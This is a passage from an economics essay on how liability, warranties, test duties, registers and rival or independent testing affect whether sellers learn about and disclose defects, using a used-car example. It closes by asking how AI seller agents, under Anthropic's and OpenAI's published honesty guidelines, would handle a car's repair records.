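Under strict liability, buyers know that the firm will compensate them, so they stop caring about the risk, and it makes no difference whether the firm has to disclose what it knows. The firm still wants to know about the risk because it pays for any harm. It will charge more for a product it finds to be dangerous and less for one it finds to be safe, so prices reflect bad news as well as good. A firm with no liability and no duty to disclose would keep the bad news to itself.

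Strict liability removes the reward for ignorance, but it doesn't guarantee enough testing, because a firm that receives only part of a test's benefit may still skip it. The value of a test to the firm is E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), the same as under a duty to disclose. The duty lowers what buyers will pay by the amount of the harm, and strict liability raises the firm's costs by the same amount, so profit is the same. In the earlier example, where 75% of products do harm of 6, a test is worth 0.225 to society but only 0.175 to the firm, so a firm whose test costs 0.2 won't run it under either rule.

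### Warranties and stakes

Sellers can also accept liability voluntarily by offering a warranty. Unlike showing a clean inspection report, this doesn't require knowing the car's condition. An owner who has never inspected the car, and cannot prove they haven't, can still offer a full warranty and net $8,200.

Grossman argued that buyers who reason correctly would push sellers into offering full warranties. He assumed that buyers dislike risk and that a single seller can charge them the most they would pay for a product with a full warranty. No other arrangement creates more value, so a seller who prefers to offer less must expect to profit at the buyer's expense. Buyers infer that the seller is trying to mislead them and refuse to buy. The argument needs only one seller, whereas in Spence's earlier theory, buyers compare many sellers and know from past sales that better products come with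 bigger warranties.

A private owner may be less able to bear the risk than Grossman's seller. A dealer with hundreds of cars can budget for an average of $1,800 per car, but someone selling their only car faces a 30% chance of a $6,000 bill.

The terms of the warranty also matter. Daughety and Reinganum point out in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that most warranties cover only repair or replacement. That can be enough to protect the buyer if the fault appears soon after the sale, does no other damage and still costs $2,000 to fix. An owner who gives such a warranty without inspecting then nets $10,000 − 0.3 × $2,000 = $9,400, which is $500 more than by inspecting first, and the buyer is no worse off. But if the gearbox fails on a motorway, a new gearbox may cover only a small part of the buyer's loss, and the seller again has something to gain by not inspecting.

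Staked guarantees cut false claims in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, but they need careful wording. A seller who stakes money on "this gearbox is sound" loses it if the gearbox is faulty, whether or not the seller knew. If the guarantee is only "we know of no faults", the seller can keep the money safe by never inspecting.

The stake must also allow for faults that buyers miss or can't prove. If buyers succeed in half of cases, the stake must be $12,000 for the average payment to be $6,000. Courts may refuse to enforce a stake that large, because the penalty doctrine bars agreed damages above the expected loss. Daughety and Reinganum raise this problem for warranties large enough to signal safety. A marketplace that already holds the seller's money wouldn't have to sue for it, though the seller might sue to get it back.

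### When the seller doesn't pay in full

Even under strict liability, buyers usually bear part of the loss. Daughety and Reinganum point out that each side pays its own legal costs and that it can be hard to prove the product caused the harm. A gearbox that fails six months after the sale might have been faulty all along, or the buyer might have ruined it. Some sellers also can't pay, and a dealer could even sell its worst cars through a company with almost no assets.

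Suppose sellers pay half of the $6,000 on average. Buyers who believe that nobody knows about any faults will pay $9,100 for an uninspected car. An owner who hides a known fault keeps $9,100 − $3,000 = $6,100, which is $2,100 more than the faulty car is worth, compared with a gain of $4,200 without liability. If sellers have only $2,000 each and buyers know it, the gain is $2,800.

Partial liability can be enough to make worried owners inspect. In the market with the $1,500 fee, a worried owner who skips the inspection does best when buyers mistake the car for a confident owner's. Even then, the owner would do better to inspect and repair if sellers must pay more than five-eighths of the loss. Where sellers lack the money to pay, lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance. An insurer would bear the cost of hidden faults and so have its own reasons to ask for an inspection.

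A buyer who will be fully compensated has less reason to treat the gearbox gently. The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which the seller doesn't pay if the buyer was careless. Polinsky and Shavell found that this defense gives firms a reason to volunteer that a product needs precautions, such as taking a drug only with meals or driving slowly in snow in a car that tends to skid. Buyers pay less for a product that needs such care, so the firm indirectly bears the cost of their precautions as well as the cost of the harm. It does best by telling them exactly how careful to be. For a used car, though, the defense means arguing in court about how the buyer drove.

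Daughety and Reinganum found that combining strong liability with a duty to disclose can do harm. In their model, the firm knows how safe its product is, and buyers can infer the safety from the price. If the firm bears little liability, safe products cost more to make, and a safe firm sets its price even higher to show that it is safe. It then sells too few, and a duty to disclose may help. If the firm bears a lot of liability, safe products cost less overall, and a safe firm usually shows its safety with a low price, which increases sales. Disclosure would let it raise the price and sell less, leaving society worse off even when disclosure is free. These firms already know how safe their products are, so the result applies only to revealing information, not to whether firms would test.

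### Duties to test, and liability for not testing

Where faults are hard to prove or sellers can't pay, the law can require the test itself. Such rules can be narrow, so a firm can comply fully and remain ignorant of everything the rule leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, and don't have to check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame of a set strength for 30 minutes, but don't have to go on for longer or find out whether the smoke is poisonous. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the limits of such regulation to what regulators don't know, such as how much a test would cost each firm.

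In the car example, the value of a duty to inspect depends on the fee and on whether a repair is possible. If a repair is possible and the fee is $500, inspecting every car gains a net $700 per car. If no repair is possible, it wastes $500 per car. With the $1,500 fee, inspection gains a net $900 on each worried owner's car but loses $700 on each confident owner's car. There are three times as many confident owners as worried ones, so a duty covering everyone loses an average of $300 per car. A duty that applied only after a warning sign, such as a mechanic's note or a repeated complaint, would avoid much of this waste. It would also need a minimum standard for the test, or a dealer could comply with just a short drive.

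Courts could instead make sellers liable for any fault that reasonable testing would have revealed. This would extend constructive knowledge to owners who had seen no warning signs. Under this rule, a court might find that the owner should have paid for a $500 inspection worth $1,200 on average, and order the owner to pay $6,000 for the fault. An owner who expects this would do better to inspect and repair, netting $8,900 instead of $8,200.

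At $1,500, however, skipping the inspection looks reasonable for an average car. A worried owner would therefore escape liability unless the buyer could prove what the owner had suspected, which strict liability doesn't require. A seller who has run the reasonable test also has nothing to gain from a better one, just as Polinsky and Shavell's firms had no reason to exceed the legal standard of care. And a judge who knows that the gearbox failed may overestimate how obvious the need to check it was.

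Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its paperwork, the developer could still gain by not looking for problems. That would be harder if auditors could demand tests or run their own.

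### Recording tests in advance

A register of tests makes missing results visible, because anyone who plans to run a test first enters it in a public record, as researchers do with clinical trials.

A register of all tests stops a dealer from quietly repeating a test until the car passes. In the road test example, 46.7% of faulty cars pass a single drive. If the dealer secretly drives each car twice and shows only the better result, about 72% of faulty cars pass. A car with a certificate is then worth about $8,590 on average, but a buyer who believes there was only one drive pays $9,000. With a register, the buyer would see both drives.

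But a register also makes hidden testing visible, which leaves owners in the simple car market with no reason to test. That saves $500 if nobody could have used the result, but if a buyer could have acted on it, that benefit is lost. A register therefore addresses secret retests and selective reporting, but addressing ignorance also requires liability or a duty to test.

Registers need enforcement too, since many clinical trial results are reported late. A seller agent could automatically register each inspection before ordering it, but it could not record that an owner heard a noise in the engine and decided not to ask anyone about it.

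### Letting somebody else look

If buyers inspect before they pay, the seller can't profit from ignorance. A buyer who is about to pay $8,200 for an uninspected car has a 30% chance of overpaying by $4,200. Avoiding that is worth $1,260 on average, well above the $500 inspection fee. The drawback is that three people bidding for the same car might spend $1,500 in total to learn the same thing.

A duty to disclose can make buyers less careful. *When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory Disclosure Backfires* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021) models sellers who can't prove quality but can certify a trait that tends to go with it, such as organic production or place of origin. Buyers can't verify the trait, but they can learn the actual quality with some effort. If the effort is small, there is an equilibrium in which no seller certifies the trait. Sellers of poor goods want to certify it to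 discourage buyers from checking, so buyers treat voluntary certification as a bad sign.

If the law requires labels, buyers may rely on them and stop checking. Sellers of good products then lose profit, while sellers of bad ones may gain. Buyers can still benefit if the label is informative enough and the mix of products stays the same. When sellers can enter and leave the market, adding compulsory labels to an equilibrium without labels doesn't raise average quality or buyers' welfare. Bilancini and Boncinelli suggest, as an untested illustration, that labels for food without genetically modified ingredients may have had this effect.

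For cars, the trait might be having had only one owner. Suppose 95% of such cars are sound, so buyers will pay $9,700 for a car they know has had one owner. An inspection would then save a buyer only 0.05 × $5,700 = $285 on average, less than the fee. Buyers stop inspecting, and anyone selling a faulty one-owner car gets $9,700 for it. A rule requiring sellers to disclose the fault itself would avoid this problem, but only if somebody had found the fault.

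Rivals have a stronger motive to look for defects. In 2002, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium. One of Sony's competitors reputedly reported the cable to them, and Sony lost $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) uses this case to introduce a model in which firms test each other's products and report violations to a regulator. Rivals are often better at testing than officials because they already have the equipment and know which suppliers are unreliable. A regulator might have to spend up to $200,000 to test all of the roughly 3,000 materials in one computer for six banned substances, but could cheaply confirm a rival's specific report.

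Rivals can also find problems that an official test doesn't cover. Whirlpool showed that some of LG's refrigerators performed poorly in actual use, and the US Department of Energy stopped LG from selling them under the Energy Star label.

In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a firm knows only how likely its product is to comply. If a rival finds a violation, the firm loses its sales whatever it knew, so ignorance doesn't protect it. Testing by the regulator can weaken this threat, because rivals gain less from their own tests, and so test less, when the regulator would probably catch the violation anyway. Compliance stays the same when the regulator tests a little, but can fall when it tests a lot.

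Relying on rivals to test each other works best with a moderate number of strong brands selling high-quality products. Rivals don't test a firm with a poor product, because they gain little from removing it from the market, so that firm doesn't comply. The same is probably true of a private owner selling one used car. A rival dealer would have more reason to expose a large chain that sells hundreds of cars.

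Independent testing bodies such as Consumer Reports in the United States and Stiftung Warentest in Germany don't need a competitive motive, but they can't test everything. Song and Vollstaedt (2022), in *How to Make Better and/or Cheaper Products Accessible to Buyers*, report that Stiftung Warentest's samples usually cover 2% to 33% of the available products. They propose letting sellers apply for a test by paying a deposit and stating their product's quality. The testing body rules out a product if another applicant claims to offer at least the same quality at a lower price, or higher quality at the same price or less. It then tests the remaining products and returns their sellers' deposits. A seller whose statement turns out to be false pays a fee that depends on its revenue.

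In a laboratory experiment, buyers did significantly better under this system than when the testing body chose products at random. The sellers in the experiment chose their own quality and so always knew it. But the fee depends on whether the statement is true, so a seller who didn't know the quality would have to find out, claim less or take the risk. The system suits products made in large numbers, because it could reveal that a type of gearbox often fails but not whether a particular car has the fault.

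### What the agent itself could do

The dealer in the earlier example sold a faulty car because its seller agent couldn't access the workshop's records. Connecting the agent to those records would remove the $200 the dealer gained by keeping them separate, as long as the agent also disclosed what it found. Searching existing records costs almost nothing, unlike an inspection, so a rule requiring sellers to do it is unlikely to cause much waste, though it wouldn't reveal defects in a car that nobody has examined.

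The agent could also state what it has and hasn't checked, including which records it can't see and whether it has an inspection report. Like the register, this statement protects buyers from hidden reports but doesn't produce new ones.

A question to the owner could do more. Before listing the car, the agent might ask whether anything has made the owner think of having it checked. If a worried owner admits to hearing a noise and the agent tells buyers, they will pay $6,400 for the uninspected car. Even at a fee of $1,500, the owner then does better by having the car inspected and repaired, which nets $7,300. If owners answer honestly, the question has the same effect as full liability. An owner could lie, but the lie would leave a record that a buyer could later use in court.

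Whether agents do any of this depends partly on the companies that train them. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but shouldn't represent the other side's interests.

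The buyer's protection therefore depends on the buyer's role. If Claude negotiates by message for a private owner, the buyer is an outsider, and Claude may keep some things to itself. If a dealer puts Claude on its website, the buyer is the user. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, and not to follow a business's instructions if that means withholding information in ways that damage the user's interests. But it also wants Claude to follow unusual instructions that could plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Claude might see a dealer's instruction not to discuss repairs as legitimate until a buyer asks about the gearbox.

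These rules cover what Claude says and omits. Anthropic also asks Claude to acknowledge when it lacks relevant knowledge, and this would support telling the buyer which records it can't see. None of this requires Claude to find out whether the car is faulty.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that knows nothing about a defect can meet that standard. An earlier version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, also ruled out lying "by omitting important context", but that doesn't cover defects the agent doesn't know about.

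The value of care in the new Model Spec comes closer to a duty to inquire. It includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms, and a careful car dealer would normally look up a car's repair history. That is a generous reading of a general principle, and OpenAI would have to spell it out before anyone could rely on it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026) highlights a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating. This might stop an agent from passing an awkward task to a second agent, but not a dealer from giving inspection and sales to separate agents from the start. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen 2026) notes that OpenAI itself says its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

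### When rivals use less candid agents

A principal may object that a candid agent loses money to competitors. This can happen in the earlier market with worried and confident owners if inspections are too expensive and nobody can make repairs. If half of the owners in each group use candid agents, which pass on warning signs, and buyers can't tell which agents do so, a car with no reported warning sign is worth about $8,460 on average. A worried owner gets that price with a less candid agent but only $6,400 with a candid one, a difference of about $2,060. If no agents were candid, every owner would get $8,200, so each owner who switches to a candid agent slightly raises the price of cars with no reported warning sign and makes it more profitable for the others not to switch.

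The result is very different if buyers can recognize candid agents, because a confident owner with a candid agent can then get $8,800. Confident owners therefore choose these agents, and buyers infer that anyone using another kind is probably worried about the car. The price for those owners falls to $6,400, so they gain nothing from having a less candid agent. This is the same unraveling that occurs with inspection reports, except that buyers draw their inference from the choice of agent.

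A private owner has no reputation with buyers, but a widely used model might. One of Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude to be honest is that Claude deals with so many people that one deception can damage trust in later conversations. A model's reputation would help the owner of a sound car only if buyers could confirm which model they were dealing with, and that the owner hadn't told it to keep quiet or withheld the car's records from it.
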